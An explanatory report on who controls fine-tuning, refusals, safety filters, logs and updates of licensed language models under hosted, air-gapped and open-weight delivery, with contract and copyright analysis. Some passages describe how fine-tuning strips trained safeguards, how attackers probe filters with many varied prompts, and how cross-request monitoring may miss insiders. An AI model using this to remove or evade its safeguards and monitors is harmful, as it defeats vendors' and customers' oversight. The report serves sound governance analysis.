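# Who controls fine-tuning and safety filters when an AI model is licensed

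## What parts of a licensed model can be changed, and what does a licence hand over?

Most organisations that use a large language model (a computer program that writes text) license it from a vendor, the company that trained it or holds the rights to it. These customers can include banks, hospitals and defence ministries. The vendor has usually trained the model to decline some requests, added separate programs that block others, and written rules about what customers may do with it. Customers often want to change some of this. Whether they can depends on the contract and on how the vendor delivers the model. These can conflict, for example when the contract permits a change that the customer has no technical means of making.

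### Seven things that somebody controls

The most basic part of a licensed model is its weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that are set during training and determine how the model responds to any input. They are stored in a file. *Aletheia* (Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic assistant for clinics in sub-Saharan Africa built from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small downloadable model with 3.09 billion weights. The compressed version takes up 1.93 gigabytes and runs on an ordinary laptop. Refusal behaviour, the trained tendency to decline certain requests, is stored in the same file. The file contains no written rule about, for example, dosage questions that someone could delete, so changing what the model refuses means changing the weights.

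The usual way to change a licensed model is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. It either rewrites the model's weights or adds a small set of new ones. Walusimbi and colleagues added about 60 million weights, 1.94% of the model's total, and trained them on 27,000 examples of clinical reasoning in under two hours on one rented processor. Customers can also fine-tune a model without holding its weights. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes services in which customers upload examples and the vendor's machines do the training. Vendors can screen those examples. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023) pointed out that they can't do this once someone has downloaded the weights. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals when nobody meant to change them.

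A system prompt is standing text that the organisation running an application places before every conversation, describing what the model is for, who is asking and what to avoid. Rewriting it takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights. However, the model may not follow it, and vendors rank it below their own instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts among instructions from OpenAI, developers (the customers who build on its models) and users. If the training worked, a customer's prompt can therefore loosen only the restrictions that the vendor left adjustable.

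A safety filter is a program separate from the model's weights, often a smaller model, that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. For example, the AI company Anthropic released two models in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners. Requests that trigger Fable 5's filter go to a less capable model. Anyone who runs a model, not just its vendor, can put a filter in front of it, and *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026) lists existing tools for this, including Meta's LlamaFirewall and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails.

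A monitoring hook is a point where the system records prompts, outputs or risk scores and makes them available to someone. Moving the hook changes who can see this information without changing the model's answers. For its strongest models, Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days to help manage malicious activity, deeplearning.ai reported in *Behold Mythos!* (2026). When Google's Gemini models run on a customer's premises, the customer gets audit logs, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The Aletheia assistant's software has no code that opens an outside connection, so it sends no monitoring data to anyone.

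The usage policy is contract text that lists forbidden uses, whether or not any software blocks them. For example, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, which govern machines cut off from outside networks, forbid clinical use of the generative AI services. A doctor could still type in a clinical question, but this would put the doctor's employer in breach of the contract.

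Lastly, someone decides which version of the model runs and whether it runs at all. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that evening that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. It got a reply at 6.57 Pacific time and an error message at 6.59 that the model was not available. Access returned on 1 July.

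Where a control sits largely determines whether it survives modification. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) concludes that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. Whether they do depends heavily on who runs the platform. Ansari distinguishes the developer, the deployer, the end user and the fine-tuner, but one organisation can fill several of these roles. A customer that both retrains a model and runs it can remove the platform controls too.

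### What the contract does not mention

A licence grants listed rights, such as running the model for a fixed term, and the vendor keeps the rest. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract spells out, and residual rights of control, which cover every use of an asset that the contract does not give to someone else. In their theory, owning an asset means holding its residual rights. They give the example of a publisher who orders a set number of copies of a book from a printer and then learns that another run would be profitable. The contract does not cover another run, so the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

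This matters because contracts cannot cover everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) lists the reasons: drafters fail to foresee some events, find others too expensive to write down, and leave out terms that no court could check at reasonable cost. The paper compares contracts with the goals that engineers give to AI systems, but the same reasons apply to a model licence. At signing, nobody can name the drugs that will come to market, the ways users will find to get round a filter, or the corrections that will then be needed. Before restoring Fable 5 in July, Anthropic trained a new filter to block the bypass that had led to the export controls, and acknowledged that it would flag harmless coding requests more often. That decision was Anthropic's to make, and customers who had signed up in June came back to a somewhat different product.

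Grossman and Hart's formal model shows why the allocation of these rights matters even if the parties can always renegotiate. Two firms sign a contract at date 0. Each manager *i* then makes an investment *aᵢ* that no court could verify. At date 1 come the decisions that were too complex to describe in advance, *q₁* and *q₂*, and each manager receives a benefit

*Bᵢ*[*aᵢ*, *φᵢ*(*q₁*, *q₂*)],

which depends on the manager's own investment and, through the function *φᵢ*, on what both firms decide. The owner of each asset chooses its *q*. By date 1 the facts are plain to both sides and bargaining costs nothing, so they reach the efficient decisions whoever owns what. Ownership settles how they split the gain, because the owner can refuse. Both managers see this coming at date 0, and it distorts what they invest.

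The same problem arises when the asset is a model instead of a press. The customer invests in connecting the model to its records and retraining its staff, while the vendor invests in refusals and filters. If the vendor holds the residual rights, the customer may invest less, because it will have to bargain for each later change after it has become dependent on the model. If the customer holds them, the vendor has less reason to spend money on safeguards that someone else may remove. Grossman and Hart argue that one side should acquire control when this raises its own productivity by more than it lowers the other's.

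This theory is useful for thinking about licences, but it fits AI imperfectly. It counts only the benefits to two parties, while the people a badly modified model could hurt are often someone else. It also treats owning an asset as the same as controlling it, which is nearly true of a printing press but not of a file that anyone can copy.

### Three forms of delivery

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a range of ways to release a model, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists six levels of access along that range. Three forms of delivery are enough to explain who can change what.

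A hosted model runs on the vendor's machines or a cloud partner's, and the customer reaches it over a network. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the case for this "structured access", which is that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the file, under a licence that may or may not restrict use. Solaiman noted that the developer then has great difficulty tracking misuse.

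The customer-hosted closed model lies between them. It runs in the customer's own facility or network, but its weights stay secret. Google offers Gemini this way on a sealed server, and VentureBeat's article *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that nobody, including the customer, can extract or inspect the weights. If the machine detects a violation, it shuts down, the model disappears, and the hardware has to go back to the manufacturer or to Google. Under Google's terms for its air-gapped service, the main generative models are "not licensed to Customer". Google operates them, and the customer gets answers through an interface.

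A licence may grant a customer the right to a change it cannot make itself, or forbid one that it can. A customer that negotiates looser filters on a hosted model might still have to wait for an engineer at the vendor to change the setting. A customer that has downloaded the weights under a restrictive licence can make a forbidden change without the vendor's help. Vendors also rely on contract terms where they lack technical control. Google cannot push updates to machines it cannot reach, so it requires customers who operate its air-gapped software themselves to install each new release within 30 days.

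### A hospital and a dosage question

Suppose a hospital group licenses a model to help its pharmacists, and the model refuses to answer some questions about drug doses, such as how much gentamicin to give a three-kilogram newborn. The hospital group must first find out which layer produced the refusal. It may come from the weights, from a filter, or from a line that a cautious software supplier put in the system prompt.

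Guessing which questions a safety filter diverts is unreliable. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) put 500 consumer health questions to Fable 5 in the four days before its suspension. The filter diverted 243 of them to the weaker model, including "Can you survive ovarian cancer?", but none of the 21 questions about treatment. A hospital that blamed the filter for missing dosage answers that week might well have been wrong. The team did not record whether the weaker model answered the diverted questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it, which hospitals could not have done themselves. The change cut biology-related diversions by about 85% and opened up more clinical work.

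The table shows who could fix the dosage refusal through each control.

| Control | Hosted | Customer-hosted closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Vendor, by training a new version | Vendor, by training a new version; the hospital cannot read the file | Hospital, by altering the file or switching to another model |
| Fine-tuning | Hospital, if the vendor sells a tuning service; the vendor can reject the data | Hospital, if the installed product includes a tuning tool | Hospital, with any data it likes |
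| System prompt | Hospital, by explaining that pharmacists are asking; works only on refusals the vendor left adjustable | Same as hosted | Hospital; trained refusals may still override the prompt |
| Safety filters | Vendor, by retraining or loosening the filter; hospital only through settings the vendor offers | Vendor, in a new release; hospital only through settings the vendor offers | Hospital, which chooses whether any filter runs |
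| Monitoring hooks | No direct fix; the vendor's logs can show which layer blocked the question | No direct fix; the hospital's logs may show it | No direct fix; the hospital sees whatever it chooses to record |
| Usage policy | Vendor, by agreeing to an exception for clinical use | Same as hosted | Vendor, if the licence restricts clinical use; otherwise there is nothing to waive |
| Updates or withdrawal | Vendor, at any time; a later update may bring the refusal back | Vendor issues the release; whoever operates the machine installs it | Hospital, which can keep a version that works |

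The system prompt is the obvious thing to try first, since the hospital can rewrite it the same day under all three forms. The usage policy is the easiest to forget, but if it bars clinical use, as Google's does, the hospital would still be in breach even after the model stopped refusing.

It is also unclear whether the hospital should want the refusal removed. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested eight models on questions about over-the-counter medicines. They answered correctly between 44.8% and 62.2% of the time, and some frequently approved prohibited doses. *User Beware*, by Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, asked freely available models for antibiotic doses for patients with kidney impairment and got highly variable answers, some with invented citations. Other refusals are plainly mistaken, and *CLINIC* (2025) includes a test for medical models that refuse safe questions because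 of words such as "overdose". A narrow exception is therefore more sensible than removing the refusal entirely.

The Aletheia team had the weights and could have trained the model to answer anything, but they chose to add a refusal rule. They report that a small fine-tuned model will ordinarily answer the gentamicin question, and that a wrong number in that answer is the most harmful thing the system could produce. A short program therefore screens each question before it reaches the model and refuses five kinds of request, including weight-based doses for children. It sorted all 21 test questions correctly. Because the rule is written in ordinary code, retraining the model does not remove it.

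If the hospital fine-tunes the model to allow an exception, the training may also change other behaviour. Preserving alignment means that after a modification the model still refuses what its vendor trained it to refuse, stays honest, and follows its intended instructions. Vendors publish some of those intentions. Anthropic lists honesty and real usefulness to operators and users among the properties it wants, but concedes in *Claude's Constitution* that the model's behaviour might not always match. The modified model should therefore be compared with the same model before the change, leaving aside the exception the hospital asked for. Answering the pharmacist about gentamicin would not count as a loss of alignment, but it would be a loss if the same training led the model to help an anonymous user work out a lethal dose, make up figures it used to admit it lacked, or ignore the hospital's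 instruction to send doubtful cases to a doctor. Loosening a filter cannot change the model in these ways because it leaves the weights as they were, but more of what the model was already willing to write will reach the user.

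## Who holds these controls in commercial licences?

A customer can license a hosted model from the company that trained it or from a cloud company that resells it. Anthropic offers its Claude models directly and through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. OpenAI sells its models directly and through clouds such as Microsoft's Azure. The choice of seller can matter as much as the choice of model. A hospital that moved from OpenAI to Azure, for example, would keep the same model but deal with a different company about its filters and logs. Microsoft runs the OpenAI models it sells on its own machines and promises that OpenAI cannot see customers' prompts, answers or training data. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's data rules for its strongest models apply on every cloud that offers them.

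### Fine-tuning on the vendor's machines

The customer does fairly little of the work in hosted fine-tuning. Under OpenAI's procedure, the customer writes at least ten example prompts, each with the answer it wants (OpenAI recommends starting with 50), and uploads them. OpenAI's machines then update the weights, which takes minutes or hours. The customer receives an identifier to put in its requests, but not a file of the updated weights.

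On Azure, the customer has exclusive use of its fine-tuned model and can delete it at any time. It can also copy the model between regions and subscriptions within the same tenant (one organisation's account). A customer that leaves Azure can take its training examples to another vendor, but it would have to train again from the start.

Hosted fine-tuning became harder to buy during 2026. On 7 May OpenAI closed its self-serve service to organisations that had never used it, and in July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. Their existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, so a version of GPT-4.1 trained in the first days of that month will be usable for little more than a week.

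OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to move faster. GPT-5 users got six months' notice, while GPT-4.1 users got three, and OpenAI's schedule includes no reason for the difference.

Microsoft plans to let Azure customers train GPT-4.1 until at least April 2027 and run the fine-tuned models until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI's own shutdown. In February 2026, it extended training on GPT-4o for existing customers. A Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had fine-tuned versions of the two models.

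Anthropic has offered less. Its *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku, then the company's smallest and fastest model. When the service became generally available that November, AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In mid-2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku among the models customers could fine-tune, along with Amazon's own Nova and Titan models. Google offered fine-tuning of its Gemini 2.5 models on its Vertex AI platform in 2025.

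The vendor also decides whether the customer's examples are acceptable. Microsoft scans the training data and fails the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity. It tells the customer only which categories it found, such as violence or self-harm. If the data passes, Microsoft tests the finished model for harmful answers before the customer can use it, and records only whether the model is deployable. OpenAI's *Safety checks* likewise covers all fine-tuned models.

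Customers have had trouble predicting the outcome of this screening. One OpenAI customer, in the forum post *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, ran every example through OpenAI's public tool for detecting harmful text, which flagged almost nothing, but OpenAI then rejected the file as unsafe. Another wrote in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a dataset which had once produced an acceptable model now produced one that failed, with every setting unchanged. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. Two users' complaints don't show how common the problem is, but they do show that a vendor can change its screening without the customer knowing. A hospital's training examples about overdoses might well be flagged as self-harm. A later section covers how much dangerous training data such screening catches.

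Control is also divided within the customer's own organisation. On Azure, Microsoft lets people with an ordinary user role train a model, but only those with an owner role can deploy it.

### Which filters a customer can loosen

Azure has the most clearly documented filter settings. Its filters check both the user's prompt and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate what they find as low, medium or high in severity. The customer picks a threshold for each category. The threshold names are easy to misread because "high" is the permissive setting.

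| Setting | What the filter blocks | Who may choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content of low, medium or high severity | Any customer |
| Medium | Content of medium or high severity | Any customer |
| High | Only content of high severity | Any customer |
| Annotate only | Nothing; the software labels the content and lets it through | Customers with Microsoft's approval |
| Off | Nothing | Customers with Microsoft's approval |

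Microsoft accepts applications for the last two settings only from customers that have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. A large hospital group could probably apply. A small clinic with no account manager could set the self-harm filter to "high" immediately, but it couldn't turn the filter off, even with good reasons.

These settings get more complicated with agents, which are systems that use a model to take actions such as searching records or sending messages. Microsoft lets customers give an agent its own set of filters, which fully replace the filters on the underlying model. This feature was still in preview in mid-2026. If the hospital's security team sets a strict violence filter on the model and another department builds an agent with a lenient one, the lenient filter applies, even though neither the vendor nor the security team has loosened anything. If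 the department sets no filter on what the agent sends to its tools and gets back from them, nothing scans that traffic.

Google gave customers more freedom by letting any Vertex AI customer in 2025 switch off the adjustable filters for four similar categories, though a filter for child sexual abuse material stayed on. Anthropic's real-time filters on its strongest models apply to all traffic, even for customers with special data arrangements. Some vendors loosen filters for users whose identity and purpose they have verified, as a later section describes.

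A vendor can also restrict individual users without affecting the customer's other users. If OpenAI's monitoring suggests that someone is breaking its rules, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs more checks, or block that person from the model.

### Who keeps the logs

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store the content after processing a request. OpenAI decides whether to approve them, and approved customers take on duties in return, including making sure that their users follow OpenAI's policies.

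Zero retention has several exceptions. Fine-tuning isn't eligible, so training files remain on OpenAI's systems until the customer deletes them. OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse. It may also declare a model ineligible for zero retention for a particular customer, on written notice. If it does this to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read content that its software has flagged.

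Microsoft stops storing a customer's prompts for human review once it has approved the customer for what it calls modified abuse monitoring. The customer can confirm this by checking that "ContentLogging" is set to "false" in its account settings. Software may still examine each prompt as it arrives. If it detects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can limit access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft concedes that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

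In some countries, the law requires vendors to retain data and monitor use. In *Anthropic发布Mythos级模型后微软限制员工使用* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, the lawyer You Yunting points out that China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep logs for at least six months, and that separate rules require AI providers to review users' inputs and report illegal content. Chinese vendors therefore can't promise business customers that they will keep none of their data, though they often promise not to train on it.

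### The dispute over retention in 2026

Until June 2026, large American customers expected zero data retention from their vendors. Anthropic then set a minimum retention period of 30 days for its Fable and Mythos models. It argued that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different prompts to find a way round the filters. Software that checks each request alone and then discards it cannot detect this pattern.

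Many customers disliked this. *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an unnamed adviser who described an "almost allergic reaction". According to The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears*, the data company Palantir, the chipmaker Nvidia and the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton were among those that demanded new guarantees or cut their use. They mainly worried that a vendor might learn from their trade secrets. Anthropic and OpenAI deny training on business customers' data without permission, but they collect metadata about how people use their products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* notes that it is hard to find out exactly what this metadata contains.

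A Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, by 李, in *AI数据隐私担忧升温*, describes what some of these companies did:

- Palantir stopped offering Fable to its own customers and asked Anthropic for a promise of zero retention that it could never take back.
- Nvidia kept Fable for less sensitive work, such as open-source software, and used its own Nemotron models for tasks like monitoring its supply chain.
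- Booz Allen barred staff from using Fable on proprietary cybersecurity software.
- A large American utility dropped plans to test Fable on its core power infrastructure after Anthropic refused an irrevocable promise, but went on using Anthropic's products in finance and human resources.

Only some of this amounts to leaving the vendor. Nvidia, Booz Allen and the utility mostly sorted their work by sensitivity and kept using the hosted model for the less sensitive work. Forlini reports that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir both warned companies against relying on the leading AI labs, but Microsoft was pitching its own products to OpenAI's customers at the same time.

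Both labs responded by offering to let customers hold the logs. OpenAI went first, in August, when its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer's content stays in storage that the customer controls, and automated software looks for patterns across related requests. OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's logging requirement.

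Anthropic followed in September with a system for its enterprise customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the customer can again store the logs in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. The alerts go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to review them. Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped design the system, said, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

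These systems probably work best against outsiders. If a thief uses a bank's stolen login to plan a cyberattack, the bank wants to know and will act on the alert. If someone senior at the customer is behind the misuse, an alert that goes only to the customer may achieve very little. OpenAI's design has an advantage here because OpenAI also learns that something is wrong, but a category and a severity score are little information for deciding whether to cut off a hospital. The labs have described these designs in detail, but both designs are new, so there isn't yet much evidence about how well they catch misuse.

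Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave customers the irrevocable promise that Palantir wanted. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention while they waited for the new system, but said it could modify or withdraw this arrangement. Palantir got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with zero retention. The standard terms also let OpenAI withdraw this, although Palantir may have negotiated stronger terms.

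### Closed models on the customer's machines

Some customers wanted to control the machines as well as the logs. The defence company Northrop Grumman has long run open-weight models on air-gapped servers and also runs some vendors' models on its own servers, according to 李. Microsoft has offered at least one large customer an AI system that runs entirely on private servers, for millions of dollars over several years. Forlini found companies describing this kind of control over their own chips, cloud and models as "sovereign AI", a phrase that used to refer mainly to governments.

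When a closed model moves to an air-gapped machine, the vendor no longer receives prompts or answers, so it can't notice a series of suspicious requests or block the person making them. Fixes also take longer. When Anthropic retrained Fable 5's filter in July, it could deploy the new filter to hosted customers itself. A vendor with air-gapped customers has to prepare a release, get it to each site and wait for somebody to install it. Even under Google's 30-day deadline, a known way round the filter could keep working for weeks.

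The vendor still decides what each release contains, but vendors differ in how closely they guard the weights. Google is at the strict end, supplying Gemini on a sealed server. The French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere, which both sell models for use on customers' own machines, have sometimes been less strict. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 in 2024, and Cohere published those of Command A in 2025, both for non-commercial use. Businesses had to buy a licence. A business that buys one can technically alter everything, and only the contract restricts what it may change.

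Customers also take on work that the vendor used to do. Rob Gregory, chief information security officer of the cybersecurity firm Optiv, told Forlini, "You're trading control for responsibility, right?" He was talking about open models, but much the same applies to air-gapped closed models. The hospital's staff have to install the releases, read the logs and notice if someone uses a pharmacist's account to ask about nerve agents.

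### Apple's and Microsoft's licences

A few customers are large enough to negotiate for the model itself. In January 2026, Apple and Google jointly announced that Apple would base its next generation of models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The new models would run Apple's AI features, including a new version of Siri, on Apple devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers designed to keep users' data private.

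Apple and Google did not publish the contract. According to press reports, Apple can itself fine-tune Gemini to answer the way it prefers, and can ask Google for other changes. If this is right, Apple has far more control than an ordinary Gemini customer. For example, it could decide how Siri responds to a question about self-harm without needing Google to approve each answer. Because users would blame Apple for bad answers, it also has a reason to be careful, which a smaller, less visible customer may not have.

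Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology go further, and the companies have disclosed more about them. Under their earlier agreement, Microsoft's rights did not extend to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches or exceeds people at most valuable work, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built one. Under new terms announced in October 2025, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run until 2032 and cover models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end sooner, but that category excluded model weights and fine-tuning code, so Microsoft kept its rights to those. In April 2026 the companies made the licence non-exclusive but kept the 2032 end date.

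This helps explain why Microsoft can sell OpenAI's models with its own filters and data terms, and can keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running long after OpenAI has switched off its versions.

The condition about guardrails is harder to assess. The public announcement did not define "appropriate" or name anyone to judge it. The full contract may do so. If it doesn't, it has the kind of gap that Grossman and Hart had in mind. Much would then depend on who already had the weights, because if OpenAI objected that Microsoft had made a filter too weak, Microsoft would be running the model during the dispute.

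### What customers' lawyers ask for

Most customers have much less bargaining power than Apple, so they rely on advice and standard clauses. Palantir gives its customers a handbook on negotiating zero retention with AI vendors. You Yunting suggests that Chinese companies with sensitive data either run an open model themselves or sign a separate contract that narrows the vendor's right to review content and requires it to destroy the data sooner.

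Public buyers in Europe have a fuller template in the model clauses for buying AI, which procurement experts working with the European Commission published in 2023 and updated in 2025. The clauses let the buyer keep the rights to its datasets and restrict what the supplier may do with that data. They also require the supplier to update its technical documentation whenever it substantially modifies the system.

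Advance notice of changes is perhaps the most useful term a customer can ask for. Vendors' standard notice periods mainly cover the retirement of a model, but a retrained filter or a stricter check on training data can disrupt a customer just as badly. A hospital could ask for warning of any change that affects refusals or filters, and for a period when both versions run so that it can put the same dosage questions to each. A vendor is unlikely to agree to delay fixing a dangerous bypass, and would be right to refuse, so a sensible clause would allow emergency changes and require the vendor to report them promptly afterwards.

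A clause stating that the customer owns its fine-tuned model may be worth little. If the training only added a small set of new weights, the vendor could hand those over without giving away anything important, and the customer couldn't run them without the rest of the model. The customer would do better to ask for continued hosting for a fixed time after the vendor retires the original model. OpenAI already sells dedicated capacity in some cases to customers that need a model after its shutdown date. The customer should also keep its own copies of the training examples and tests, since it will need both to rebuild the model with another vendor.

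## What can a licence still control once the weights are downloaded?

A customer that downloads an open-weight model doesn't need to negotiate notice periods or continued hosting, because nobody can retire its copy. After the download, the vendor can influence how the model is used only through the licence and any protections it trained into the weights before release.

### Safety terms in the main licences

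Most popular open-weight models come with few conditions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, in January 2026. Of these, 61.4% had a permissive licence, usually Apache 2.0 or MIT, which are both much older than large language models. Only 21.2% referred to a usage policy.

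Some developers write safety conditions into the licence. Meta does so in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025), and Google did so for its earlier Gemma models in the *Gemma Terms of Use*. Any developer can also adopt one of the Responsible AI Licences (RAILs), which list forbidden uses. OpenRAIL-M is a common one. The table gives the operative words.

| Licence | Changing the model | Passing it on | Ending the licence |
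|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Users may "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" | Keep the copyright notice and licence text | No termination clause |
| Apache 2.0 | Users may "prepare Derivative Works" | Include the licence and mark changed files | Patent rights end if the user sues over patents |
| Llama 4 | Users may "create derivative works of, and make modifications to" the model | "provide a copy of this Agreement" | Meta may terminate for a breach; the user must then "delete and cease use" |
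| Gemma before version 4 | Users may "use, reproduce, modify, Distribute", within the terms | Include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision in any agreement" | Google may terminate for a breach; the user must also delete "Model Derivatives" |
| OpenRAIL-M | Users may make and distribute derivatives | Include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" | The developer may restrict forbidden use "remotely or otherwise" |

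Apache 2.0 doesn't expressly forbid developers from adding a usage policy, but Chae and colleagues argue that one would contradict the licence, which grants broad rights unconditionally and lists every condition for passing the model on. Alibaba's Qwen models, mostly released under Apache 2.0, made up 19.2% of the sample. Alibaba has published a usage policy for Qwen, but the models' documentation and licences don't mention it, so a hospital could download Qwen and comply with its licence without learning that the policy exists.

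Permissive licences also remove a financial reason to keep safeguards. Vendors of closed models often promise to cover a customer's losses if someone sues it for copyright infringement, and Legaltech News' *Open Source AI Versus Proprietary AI Models* notes that the promise may lapse if the customer disables content filters. DeepSeek R1 (under MIT) and Qwen 3 (under Apache 2.0) come without any such promise, so a customer has no such cover to lose by switching off a filter.

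Llama users may modify the model, but Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which the licence incorporates, forbids them to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures". If a hospital trained Llama on its pharmacy records and unintentionally weakened refusals about weapons, it probably wouldn't be in breach. If it deliberately trained away the refusal to answer pharmacists' questions about gentamicin doses, it might be, depending on whether that refusal counts as a safety measure, a term the policy doesn't define. The policy also withholds rights to Llama 4's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from companies based in the European Union, including hospitals, though they may still use products that others have built with these models.

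Nvidia goes further than Meta. Under its *Open Model License Agreement*, users automatically lose their rights if they disable or "reduce the efficacy of" a safety guardrail in the model, unless they add a "substantially similar" one suited to their use. The April 2025 version had no such exception. Neither version mentions intent, so the hospital could lose its licence by accident if a trained refusal counts as a guardrail. Under the newer version, it might protect itself by adding a filter like the Aletheia team's rule for dosage questions.

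Google has loosened its licence terms. In spring 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, praising the licence's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development" (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). Its older models remain under the older terms. Google's most capable open models therefore have the fewest contractual restrictions, the reverse of what one would expect if the restrictions were mainly meant to prevent dangerous use. In April, Nvidia also introduced a separate agreement that it intends for permissive use (Nvidia, 2026).

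Other developers have switched back and forth. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (2025) reports that the image generator Stable Diffusion started with use restrictions, moved to an open-source licence and then returned to a RAIL. DeepSeek put use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under MIT. The paper attributes some of this hesitation to uncertainty about clauses that nobody has standardised or tested in court.

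### Would a court enforce the restrictions?

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that a licence can control much once the weights are downloaded. When they wrote, AI developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or an injunction. Suspending an account doesn't stop someone who has already downloaded the weights from using them.

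The main doubt about a model licence is whether anyone owns a copyright in the weights. An ordinary open-source licence works because the programmer owns the copyright in the code. Anyone who copies the code needs permission, which the licence grants on conditions, so someone who breaks those conditions is copying without permission. A US appeals court accepted this reasoning in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* in 2008. But if nobody owns a copyright in a model's weights, people don't need permission to copy them, and the developer has no such permission to withdraw.

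US copyright law protects only works with human authors. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automated process sets the model's billions of weights. The US Copyright Office has compared writing a prompt for an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits training at least as well. Copyright also doesn't cover procedures or methods of operation, and weights are arguably one or the other.

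The best counterargument is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people can't read it and a machine produced it. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. They also think a developer is unlikely to be able to protect weights as a compilation of its training data, since developers mostly gather the data automatically and don't own it.

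I find no ruling that settles the question.

In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court confirmed that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The ruling supports Henderson and Lemley's view, but the case was about a picture made by an AI system, not model weights. Chae and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there was still no settled precedent on weights.

A developer could sue for breach of contract instead. This should work best against someone who clicked "I Accept" before downloading the model. Winning is harder if the terms were only behind a link, because US courts have been sceptical of terms without real notice to users. Federal copyright law may also override a contract that creates copyright-like control over something copyright doesn't protect. In 2024 a judge used this reasoning against the social network X, which had sued a company for copying public posts. Henderson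 and Lemley expect safety restrictions to fare better than bans on building competing products, since they serve a purpose beyond controlling copies and the public has good reasons to want them enforced.

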